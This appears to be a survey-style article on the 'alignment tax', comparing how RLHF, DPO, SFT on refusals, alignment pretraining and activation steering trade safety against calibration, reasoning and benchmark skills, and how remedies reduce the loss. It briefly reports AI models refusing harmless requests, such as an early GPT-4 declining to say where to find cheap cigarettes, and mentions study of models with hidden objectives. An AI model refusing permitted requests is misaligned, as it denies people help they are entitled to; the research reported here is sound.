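The GPT-4 Technical Report also shows a loss that accuracy scores don't measure. On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI grouped GPT-4's answers by the probability the model gave them and checked how many in each group were right. Before post-training, the two figures matched closely, so answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. After post-training, they matched much less well, which made the probabilities a worse guide to which answers needed checking.

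*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF still worsen calibration, even when they improve accuracy. The chat format is part of the cause, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Scoring also contributes, because most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing.

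### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest losses come from a study of safety training that used SFT rather than preference training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to refuse harmful requests. Training made five passes over 1,000 examples. In one version, every example had the same short thought followed by a refusal, while in the other, SafeChain, the examples had long chains of thought.

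The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B. The last column is the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
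| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The short refusals lowered the average of the three reasoning scores by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points. This figure is less certain than it looks, because almost half of it comes from a ten-point drop on AIME 2024, which is a difference of only three questions out of 30.

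Two other 32-billion-parameter models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after training on the short refusals. SafeChain's effects varied more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point, or two questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer: its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

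Huang and colleagues conclude that training a model for reasoning and safety one after the other makes it hard to achieve both. But they compared the trained models only with the originals. A model trained on the same short thought 5,000 times may learn to think less, whatever the topic. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and ordinary answers. If its mathematics scores fell just as far, the refusals would not be the cause.

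Later researchers have kept the same baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and attributes that drop to the safety training, although it includes any damage from the fine-tuning itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so the length of the thoughts may not fully explain the drop.

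Narrow fine-tuning doesn't always measurably lower benchmark scores. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports no significant change in GPT-4.1's scores on GPQA, AIME 2025 or 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam after the model was fine-tuned to admit to hidden objectives. The Humanity's Last Exam result is the most informative because it covers the most questions. If one version was right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, the margin of error for the difference in scores would be about ±2 points with 1,000 questions, but ±11 points with AIME's 30.

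### Teaching alignment before preference training

A developer can also steer a model during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The baseline model was trained without these documents but went through the same SFT and DPO as the others, so those two stages can't explain the difference between them.

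When the finished models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout pretraining, and to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Some individual scores fell further. With the documents present throughout, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss on ARC-Easy but lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Instruction-following scores on IFEval barely changed in any version.

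Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. It is unclear whether the documents' content caused the loss. The rest of the pretraining text came from a collection whose makers had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, too long for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. Training a model with 1% synthetic text on an unrelated subject would show how much of the loss is due to the alignment content.

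### A Korean model that learned to be brief

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026), the size of the result depends on the choice of baseline. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short, plain answers, which cut the median answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152 and the share of answers with bullet points from 97.3% to 0.6%. Han then tested two behaviours the training had not targeted.

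One test asked 8,139 questions about social groups where the context gave too little information, so the right answer was "unknown". The original model gave a different answer 18.6% of the time. Training in the short style raised this rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points across three runs, only one of which differed clearly from the original. Three control runs, trained on the long answers to the same prompts, lowered the rate by an average of 1.5 points, so the short style's rate was 2.3 points higher than the controls'. Fine-tuning on these prompts had itself lowered the rate, which hid most of the short style's harm in the comparison with the original model.

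Han's other test counted how often the model included required warnings in answers about investments, such as that customers could lose money. The stricter of two detectors found the warnings in 27.6% of cases before the style training and 6.1% after it. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 400 or 800 characters the gap shrank from about 22 points to between 3 and 5, and at 100 or 200 characters it disappeared. Brevity alone was enough to remove most of the warnings, so the trained model may still have been able to give them. Han could not confirm afterwards that the right model had produced each set of answers in the original comparison, so the 22-point figure is somewhat uncertain.

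Han also gave the short-style model a round of DPO for safety. The model then correctly withheld an answer on 92.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 80.1%, while its accuracy on questions with enough information fell slightly, from 89.8% to 88.6%. But the share of answers to ordinary prompts that contained non-Korean text rose from 4.9% to 20.7%, because the model began inserting fragments of Chinese. A multiple-choice benchmark would not have revealed this. Han ran no general benchmarks, so the study doesn't show whether other skills changed.

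### Answers that grow more alike

Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers per TruthfulQA question and grouped similar ones together. All ten fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the original Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the released chat version.

That comparison covers everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining. To find the stage responsible, the study also tested a series of models built on Mistral-7B. The share was 0.0% before fine-tuning, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This supports the study's claim that DPO reduces variety more than SFT, but the effect here is small, and nobody has tested the Qwen model, where the effect was large, stage by stage. The training recipe also matters, since Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 with DPO and further reinforcement learning, reached only 0.5%.

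Less variety isn't always a loss, since a question with one right answer should get the same answer every time. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, an uncertainty estimate based on disagreement between samples will be zero.

Some information about uncertainty remains in the probabilities of individual words. In the Mistral series, average uncertainty about the next word after DPO was still 66% of the original model's. On questions where all ten answers fell into one group, a wrong answer had higher word-level uncertainty than a right one in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The signal was stronger in arithmetic, where keeping only the least uncertain half of GSM8K answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

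Lost variety also matters to anyone who samples many answers and picks the best. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved at the first attempt, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The training was on mathematics, not preferences, but the measurement problem is the same, because the training helps a user who reads one answer and hurts a user who has a good way to check 32.

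### DPO, PPO and their relatives

Few studies train the same model with several methods. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) did so with LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They started from one SFT model and applied DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT), KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which combines SFT and preference training in one step). They also tested best-of-16 sampling. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

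All the methods were about equally factual on prompts similar to the training data, but on less familiar prompts DPO and KTO were the most factual and SFT the least. DPO and PPO were the safest, and ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. PPO best balanced brevity with offering constructive alternatives when refusing. All the methods scored similarly on the combined measure of variety, unlike in the results for the Mistral series, though the two studies measured variety differently.

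Preference training improved on SFT by these measures. However, the preference data included safety examples that the SFT model had never seen, so the improvement could have come from the method, the data or both. The judge was also unevenly reliable, agreeing with human experts on 98.4% of verdicts about safety, 77.6% about factuality and only 63.2% about conciseness. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the higher win rates in earlier studies may partly reflect style rather than accuracy.

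*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports much worse results for DPO and uses a better baseline. The study started from an SFT version of Qwen3.5-4B, ran DPO eight times and compared each result with the SFT model on three tasks about company filings, with 160 questions per task. Extraction scores fell by 0.6 points, within the five-point limit set in advance. Scores fell by 3.5 points on JSON output and by 30 on routing, in which the model has to reply with one of five labels.

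In most of the preference pairs, a long analytical answer beat a shorter, vaguer one, so the data contained nothing like a bare label. This fits the pattern of losses, but three tasks are too few to establish the cause. Formatting explains only part of the damage, because invalid labels were common only for a short stretch of training, while wrong answers in a valid format kept increasing.

Extraction shows the opposite risk, because strict scoring can make a change in answer format look like a collapse in accuracy. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6% under strict scoring but 98.8% when the scorer accepted "1" in place of "Item 1".

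Throughout these runs, DPO's implicit reward kept favouring the preferred answers more strongly, even while routing fell apart.

### Sorting the results

The table lists the main before-and-after comparisons, with changes in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Training and model | Baseline | Instrument | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT and RLHF mixed with pretraining text, GPT-3 175B | Original model | Human win rate | 85% wins |
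| Ouyang and colleagues | RLHF without that text, GPT-3 175B | SFT model | SQuAD, written answers | −14 |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | RLHF, GPT-4 | Model before RLHF | Multiple-choice exams | +0.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | SFT on refusals, s1.1-32B | Original model | Three reasoning tests | −31 or −7 |
| Tice and colleagues | Added pretraining text, 6.9B | Same training without that text | Seven benchmarks | −2 to −4 |
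| Han | DPO for safety, Qwen3.8-27B | Model before DPO | Answerable social questions | −1 |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | DPO, Qwen3.5-4B | SFT model | Three structured tasks | −0.6, −3.5 and −30 |

Human win rates show the largest gains, and multiple-choice tests mostly show small changes. The large losses appear on tasks where a model has to write something exact, such as a translation, a worked solution or a label. The warm models' results fit this pattern, since they were flat on MMLU and much worse in free text.

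The evidence doesn't support a ranking of training methods. The 31-point loss came from SFT on a tiny, repetitive dataset, and the 30-point loss came from DPO on data unlike the test. In both cases, the training data seem more likely than the method to have caused the loss. A fair comparison would train models on the same examples using SFT, DPO and RLHF, then test each model on written tasks with known answers.

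**Model size.** Large models avoided the alignment tax in Bai and colleagues' study but not in Ouyang and colleagues', where RLHF without pretraining text lowered the largest model's scores the most. With solved examples in the prompt, the SQuAD score fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on DROP, HellaSwag and translation. The two studies used different tests and training data. The only benchmark on which Bai and colleagues' large models did not improve was TriviaQA, which normally requires a written answer, and this exception is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' results.

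### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that preference training has a negative tax, because it made language models far more useful. For example, raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. If the compute needed for an answer is proportional to a model's size, the smaller model produced the preferred answers with less than 1% of the compute. SFT and RLHF for the largest InstructGPT also took little compute, under 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

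Critics reply that this result is partly built into the measurement. Preference training teaches a model to write what raters prefer, and the win rate counts how often raters prefer its answers. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so learning to follow them improves both usefulness and alignment. That doesn't show that alignment in general leaves answer quality intact.

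The original model also did badly partly because it had no guidance on how to answer. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the models shrinks from ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90, so the prompt alone closed about half of it, which still leaves a substantial gain from training.

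Win rates can also miss the alignment tax by leaving out the requests where it appears. OpenAI reported that people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, but it had removed all prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, where unnecessary refusals are most likely. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and OpenAI had to add a reward for answering harmless requests. Safety can also make every request take slightly more time and compute, for example if the model considers the ethical consequences of each action before taking it.

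The disagreement is largely about which baseline to use. Compared with a raw language model, a model trained on preferences for helpfulness usually gives better answers to the requests that users actually make. To measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness, a developer would compare the finished model with one trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds and found the purely helpful models much easier to provoke into harmful answers. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Reward models trained only on harmlessness judgments did worse than chance at picking the more helpful of two answers, and some early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

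The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, the model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% with 52 billion.

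## Why preference training erodes other skills and what reduces the loss

Some losses in quality come from the desired behaviour itself, so a better training method can't remove them. For example, very short answers, like those in Han's study, leave little room for investment warnings. But worse arithmetic or translation isn't part of what people ask for when they compare two chatbot answers. If two models have learned the desired behaviour equally well but one has lost more skill elsewhere, its extra loss is a side effect of training.

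### How training for one aim damages another skill

A language model has no separate set of weights for each skill. The weights that help it choose a polite opening also help it translate and do sums. At each training step, the developer's software calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the training loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. The effect on another skill depends on that skill's own gradient:

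change in the skill's loss ≈ −step size × (preference gradient · skill gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The step also improves the skill if the total is positive and damages it if the total is negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the preference gradient is (3, 1) while the arithmetic gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the preference loss raises the arithmetic loss by about 0.2. Nothing corrects this increase, because the preference data contain no arithmetic. Over many steps, such increases can add up to forgetting.

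*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by removing the conflicting part of each step. In the example, the part of the preference gradient that lies along the arithmetic gradient is (1, −1). Subtracting it leaves (2, 2), whose dot product with the arithmetic gradient is −2 + 2 = 0. The preference loss then falls more slowly, at a rate of 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 instead of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

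The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on safety data and used about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers to find the directions to protect. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score for resisting harmful requests from 44.8% to 63.6%, but lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. With the projection, the safety score rose to 72.6% and SimpleQA accuracy was 3.4%, so the safety gain did not require a loss of factual accuracy.

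The projection protects only the skills a developer thinks to include. When the researchers used SFT instead, Qwen's score on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, fell from 77.6% to 69.5%, and the projection raised it only to 69.7%. Besides conflicting gradients, Sun and colleagues list the choice of data, badly set refusals and the training settings as sources of the tax.

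In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar projection to reinforcement learning for safety and reported no loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following.

### Learning from answers the model would not have written

The amount of forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, science questions and tool use, by SFT or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

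SFT trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model has just produced. To test whether this difference explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as with reinforcement learning. SimPO, a method related to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT when it was used with answers the model had not produced. This fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that their small models got worse because a much larger model had written most of the training answers.

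A smaller experiment isolated the effect. The researchers trained a simple network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even number counted as correct. When the researchers chose arbitrarily among the correct labels, the network forgot a lot about clothing. When they chose the ones closest to what the network already predicted, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Both sets of labels were correct, so the extra forgetting caused by the arbitrary labels was avoidable.

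In this experiment, the KL divergence from the original network on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old skills.

This result seems to conflict with InstructGPT, which lost a lot of skill during RLHF even though it was learning from its own answers. A difference in rewards may explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning finds the solution nearest the original model, but only for rewards of 0 or 1, where the model has nothing left to gain once all its answers are correct. A reward model's score has no such limit, so the language model can keep moving away from the original.

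### Which preference pairs do the damage

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* looks for the cause in individual DPO training pairs. For each pair, DPO tries to increase a margin, m:

m = ln(steered probability / original probability) for the preferred answer − the same quantity for the rejected answer

loss = −ln σ(c × m)

As before, c sets how strongly training holds the model to the original. The steered model starts out identical to the original, and m is zero for every pair, so training initially gives each pair the same weight whether or not the original ranks it correctly. If the original already strongly favours the preferred answer, the update changes the model's weights but teaches it little. Reversing a strong preference for the rejected answer takes a large change.

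Length creates another problem. Let the shift of an answer be the average of ln(steered probability / original probability) over its tokens. The margin then splits into two parts:

m = average shift of the two answers × difference in length + difference in shift × average length

The second part reflects quality, because it grows only if the model comes to favour the preferred answer's wording over the rejected one's. The first part can grow without this. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token in both answers about 1% more likely, a shift of 0.01. The second part is zero, but the first is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the loss falls even though the model hasn't learned what makes one answer better. If both answers had 200 tokens, the same change would leave the margin at zero.

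The algebra shows that length can dominate the margin, but not that it causes forgetting. To test whether it does, the researchers sorted the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into fifths, once by how strongly the original model ranked them and once by how much their lengths differed. They then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. The table gives the average loss on five benchmarks and the gain in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

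| Fifth of the pairs | Sorted by strength of ranking: loss | Gain | Sorted by length difference: loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Largest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

The pairs that the original ranked most strongly did by far the most damage and taught the model the least, which fits the theory well. The pairs with the most unequal lengths also did more damage, but taught the model about as much as pairs of similar length.

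The researchers combined both features with a third, the similarity between a pair's vocabulary and that of the benchmarks, because the model learned more from less similar pairs. Their method, BALIGN, keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The next table compares it with training on all 43,835 helpfulness pairs and on a random 5%.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
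|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 | 68.46 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 | 78.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 | 64.63 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 | 85.60 |
| Average of the five | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 | 76.00 |
| Preference accuracy | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 | 66.25 |

Training on all the pairs lowered average capability by 5.35 points and raised preference accuracy by 3.76 points. Training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced the capability loss to 2.09 points and kept most of the gain, so much of the loss came from the amount of training. BALIGN reduced the loss further, to 0.86 points, and raised preference accuracy by 4.61 points, more than training on all the pairs did.

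For this model, there is only weak evidence that careful selection protects skills better than random selection. BALIGN's average is 1.23 points higher, but 1.10 of those points come from HumanEval, where the difference is nine programming problems. Random selection did better on IFEval. The researchers also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, which helped it somewhat. BALIGN's advantage in preference accuracy is more convincing. With the harmlessness pairs, it raised Llama's accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.0 for random selection and 8.7 for all the pairs.

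Preference accuracy, however, is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It doesn't measure answer quality, because the model doesn't write anything. Length also affects the result, since long answers have lower total probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found only a weak link between a similar measure and how often a judge preferred a DPO model's answers. A developer who adopts BALIGN would still need to compare written answers.

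### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF, a method they called PPO-ptx. At every update they summed two gradients, one for the reward and one for predicting the pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote. The second gradient opposes changes that would make the model worse at predicting the text, which protects the many skills that prediction requires. Adding this gradient also doubled the training time.

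Ouyang and colleagues first tested whether a stronger KL penalty would be enough. On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, they penalized distance from GPT-3 itself and raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength. The reading scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts. The model can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still change on reading tests or translation, which the pretraining text covers more directly.

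PPO-ptx removed most of the largest model's losses when the prompt included solved examples. Without examples, it removed 78% of the loss on SQuAD but only 15% on DROP. A few examples raised the PPO-ptx model's DROP score from 15.2 to 33.3, so the model had evidently kept most of the skill, even though its score without examples didn't reflect this. It may, for instance, have replied in full sentences, which lose points on DROP even when they are correct.

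More training can bring the loss back. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

Most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared remedies that don't need this data. They repeatedly trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on its own highest-scoring answers. As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

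The remedies they tried included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All of them reduced the loss, and all gave up some reward. The best compromise came from a very simple method, averaging each weight's values before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

Raising α gives more of the new behaviour but preserves less of the old skills. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can test several values of α. In the researchers' experiments with PPO, averaging also worked better than a KL penalty.

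Lin and colleagues also had OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so they could compare averaging with mixing some of that data back in. They added about 400 million tokens, four times as much as the RLHF data. This worked better than averaging for reading comprehension, but worse for translation and common sense. They suspect that the added text, only about 0.03% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, contained too little material for some skills.

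The researchers attribute the benefit of averaging to the two models relying on partly different features of the text. The averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features, which the researchers expected in the early layers of the network. When they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers, both the reward and the reading score improved.

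They then developed a layer-wise version, which divides the network into three blocks and gives each its own α. It keeps the average of the three values fixed and picks the combination that best preserves the reward. This gave a better trade-off than a single α, though six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained model, the layer-wise version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gain in win rate could be due to chance. The researchers don't list Zephyr's scores before DPO alongside these, so it is unclear what share of the tax the method removed. They say it doesn't eliminate the tax.

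### What the remedies cost on the same model

Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on the same model, which makes their trade-offs easier to compare. Ordinary DPO on safety data lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score from 67.3% to 41.2% and raised its score for resisting harmful requests from 56.6% to 97.7%. The last two columns show how much of the IFEval loss each remedy removed and how much of the safety gain it kept, both as percentages.

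| Training | IFEval | Resisting harmful requests | Loss removed | Safety gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 41.2% | 97.7% | 0% | 100% |
| With LoRA | 59.0% | 87.4% | 68% | 75% |
| With weight averaging | 63.4% | 73.2% | 85% | 40% |
| With general preference data mixed in | 64.5% | 57.3% | 89% | 2% |
| With projected gradients | 63.8% | 85.9% | 87% | 71% |

Mixing in 10,000 general examples protected IFEval scores best but barely made the model safer, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen a method that lost most of the benefit of the safety training. The projection did best overall. In the SFT experiments, it increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data.

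These figures aren't enough to tell which remedy is best, because each remedy has a setting that trades skill for safety, and the table has only one setting per remedy. A different α would have kept more of the safety gain and restored less of the IFEval score. For a fair comparison, a developer would tune every remedy to the same level of safety and then compare the skills that remain.

### Leaving the large model untrained

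Another approach avoids forgetting in the large model by never changing its weights. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, found that large models without preference training rarely begin an answer people prefer, but easily continue one once they are given its opening. The difficulty of producing such an answer fell most over the first few tokens. If the desired behaviour depends mainly on how an answer begins, retraining the whole model seems unnecessary.

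Their method, weak-to-strong decoding, works in three steps:

1. A small preference-trained model drafts an answer.
2. The large model reads the draft and calculates how probable it finds each token.
3. Once the average probability over six tokens reaches 0.8, the large model discards the rest of the draft and continues from there.

The researchers made the small model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on general requests that included no mathematics or code. The small model had an alignment tax of its own, scoring lower on GSM8K and HumanEval than before the training.

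The large models did not. The table shows their scores alone and with the small model's openings.

| Large model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5% → 20.1% | 82.2% → 82.2% | 54.3% → 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5% → 23.7% | 82.3% → 82.5% | 51.8% → 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3% → 23.3% | 82.6% → 85.5% | 62.8% → 65.9% |

On mathematics, the model that finishes the answer largely determines whether the arithmetic is right. The large model usually took over early, so the small model's strengths and weaknesses had little effect. The small model scored 77.3% on GSM8K and Gemma-2-2B scored 33.6%, but the two together scored only 39.1%.

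Generating an answer this way took about as long per token as using the large model alone, but the developer has to keep two models running. The large model also remains unaligned, so anyone who can run it without the small one gets its original behaviour. The win rates start from a very low base because these large models had no chat training. Song and colleagues didn't compare their method with full preference training of the same large models, so the results don't show how much answer quality a developer would lose by using their method instead.

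### How much of the loss remains

On most of the tests above, the better remedies removed between about 70% and all of the measured loss. Most of the loss was therefore an avoidable side effect of training, though some remedies worked partly by weakening the new behaviour. The clearest cases are those where the new behaviour was not weakened, such as Qwen's factual accuracy with projected gradients and InstructGPT's reading scores, which PPO-ptx restored without making raters like the model less.

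None of these studies shows a loss that no remedy can reduce. PPO-ptx left about three points of InstructGPT's translation loss, but Ouyang and colleagues did not try averaging or projection. Projection hardly helped Qwen on AdvGLUE, but weight averaging recovered about half of that loss and general data almost three-quarters. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the loss has a lower limit that no method can beat. To find one, researchers would have to combine the remedies on a single model, hold its new behaviour constant, and keep finding the same loss.

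These studies also mostly tested their remedies on short tasks with known answers, which are easier than the tasks users would set. None reported whether its remedy restored the variety of the model's answers or the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. If the preference data reward unnecessary refusals, protecting old skills can't prevent them, and the developer has to change the data.

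## What activation steering costs compared with prompting

Like prompting, activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting, and the model's original behaviour returns when the developer stops adding the steering vector. While the vector is in use, however, it changes the model's calculations for every request, including those unrelated to the intended behaviour. Prompting takes much less work, so a developer should compare how much the steering vector lowers answer quality with how much a prompt that has the same effect lowers it.

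### How to make and apply a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers, for every token. To make a steering vector, the developer runs the model on examples with the behaviour and examples without it, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

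Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, made a harmlessness vector from pairs of answers to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of what is particular to each request and keeps what consistently separates refusing from complying.

While the model writes an answer, the developer adds the vector to its activations, multiplied by a chosen strength, k:

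new activation = old activation + k × v

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when the model shows the behaviour and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). If a new request produces the activations (0, 4), steering with a strength of 0.5 changes them to (1, 4), and steering with a strength of 5 changes them to (10, 4).

The developer can vary the steering strength continuously. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, made a vector for brevity by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer briefly. They then asked the small model Phi-3 for a film plot at strengths of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and got answers of 324, 228, 203, 81 and 23 words respectively. The last answer was a single fluent sentence with little plot.

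### Why too much strength breaks fluency

In the two-number example, the first activation is usually about 1 to 3, so 10 is far outside the normal range. Stickland and colleagues attribute the damage from steering to activations that never occurred in training, since the later layers learned to work with the ones that did. If the later layers then produce a bad word, the model has to continue from it, which can make the following words worse too.

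Answer quality can drop suddenly as steering gets stronger. When Stickland and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards harmlessness, its score on MT-Bench, the test of 80 conversations, fell from 6.53 to 6.24 at a strength of 0.25, 6.05 at 0.5 and 4.67 at 0.75. They estimate that losing one point on MT-Bench can be roughly equivalent to halving a model's pretraining compute.

Larger models also break down when steered strongly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B with a compassion vector. At high steering strengths, its answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and its MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

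One way to avoid such extremes is to add only as much as each activation needs to reach a target level. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues measured how far activations usually lie along the vector when the prompt contains the instruction, then moved each new activation to that level. In the example above, they would raise an activation of 0 by 3 and one of 2.5 by only 0.5.

### SteerScope: 23 methods and eleven side effects

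*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, the set of tests that gives the most thorough comparison of activation steering with prompting. It covers 19 activation methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and SFT on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The goal in each test was to make the model include one of 500 concepts in its answers, whatever the question.

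SteerScope takes its open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, but GPT-4o mini scores each answer by itself instead of comparing two. It gives three scores from 0 to 2:

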